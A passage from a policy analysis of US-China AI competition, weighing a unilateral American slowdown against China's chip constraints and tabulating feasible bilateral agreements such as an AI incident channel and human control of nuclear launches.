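American companies might still do some good by slowing down even if Chinese companies did not. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most advanced developer, and for now the most advanced developers are American. If they slowed down, the danger would grow more slowly until a Chinese company caught up, which would give safety researchers perhaps a few more months.

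Sceptics expect Beijing to use those months to take the lead. Their case is reasonable, since a few months is roughly America's lead in public models, and nobody could yet verify a Chinese promise to wait. The main reason to doubt them is China's shortage of chips. A developer with far less computing power can catch up by copying more easily than it can move ahead, so a short pause would probably risk parity rather than Chinese dominance. Their case is much stronger against a long pause, which would give Huawei time to build more chips.

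### Agreements that fit the present incentives

For each kind of agreement, the table shows what a state would lose if it complied and its rival did not, and how well the two governments' words and actions support such an agreement.

| Agreement | Cost of complying alone | Main obstacle | Supported now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Some embarrassment and secrecy | No definition of an incident | Yes |
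| Exchange of testing methods | Small if it excludes weapons tests | Fear of helping a rival | Yes |
| Human control of nuclear launches | Almost none | No way to check | Yes |
| Safeguards against misuse | Small, but large if they restrict open weights | China's open models | Partly |
| Human control of other major military actions | Slower reactions in combat | Beijing has not confirmed it | Weakly |
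| General slowdown | Loss of the lead, or of the chance to close it | Trump's priorities and weak verification | No |

The incident channel deserves the most work because both governments have already announced it. They could agree on a short list of events that require a call, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign network, and name the offices that must answer. They could then test the channel with the kind of exercise Xiao proposes. Separating the channel from the trade talks would also help keep it open during a quarrel over tariffs or chips.

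Success with these measures would be weak evidence that either government would accept a slowdown. A state set on winning the race whatever the consequences would still want to know that a strange attack on its power grid was an accident, so it would use the channel as readily as a cautious state. In Kydd's model, a state can show that it is not hostile only by taking a step that a hostile state would be unwilling to take. Either country could send such a signal by letting outside monitors check the workload of one of its large data centres, but neither has proposed this.
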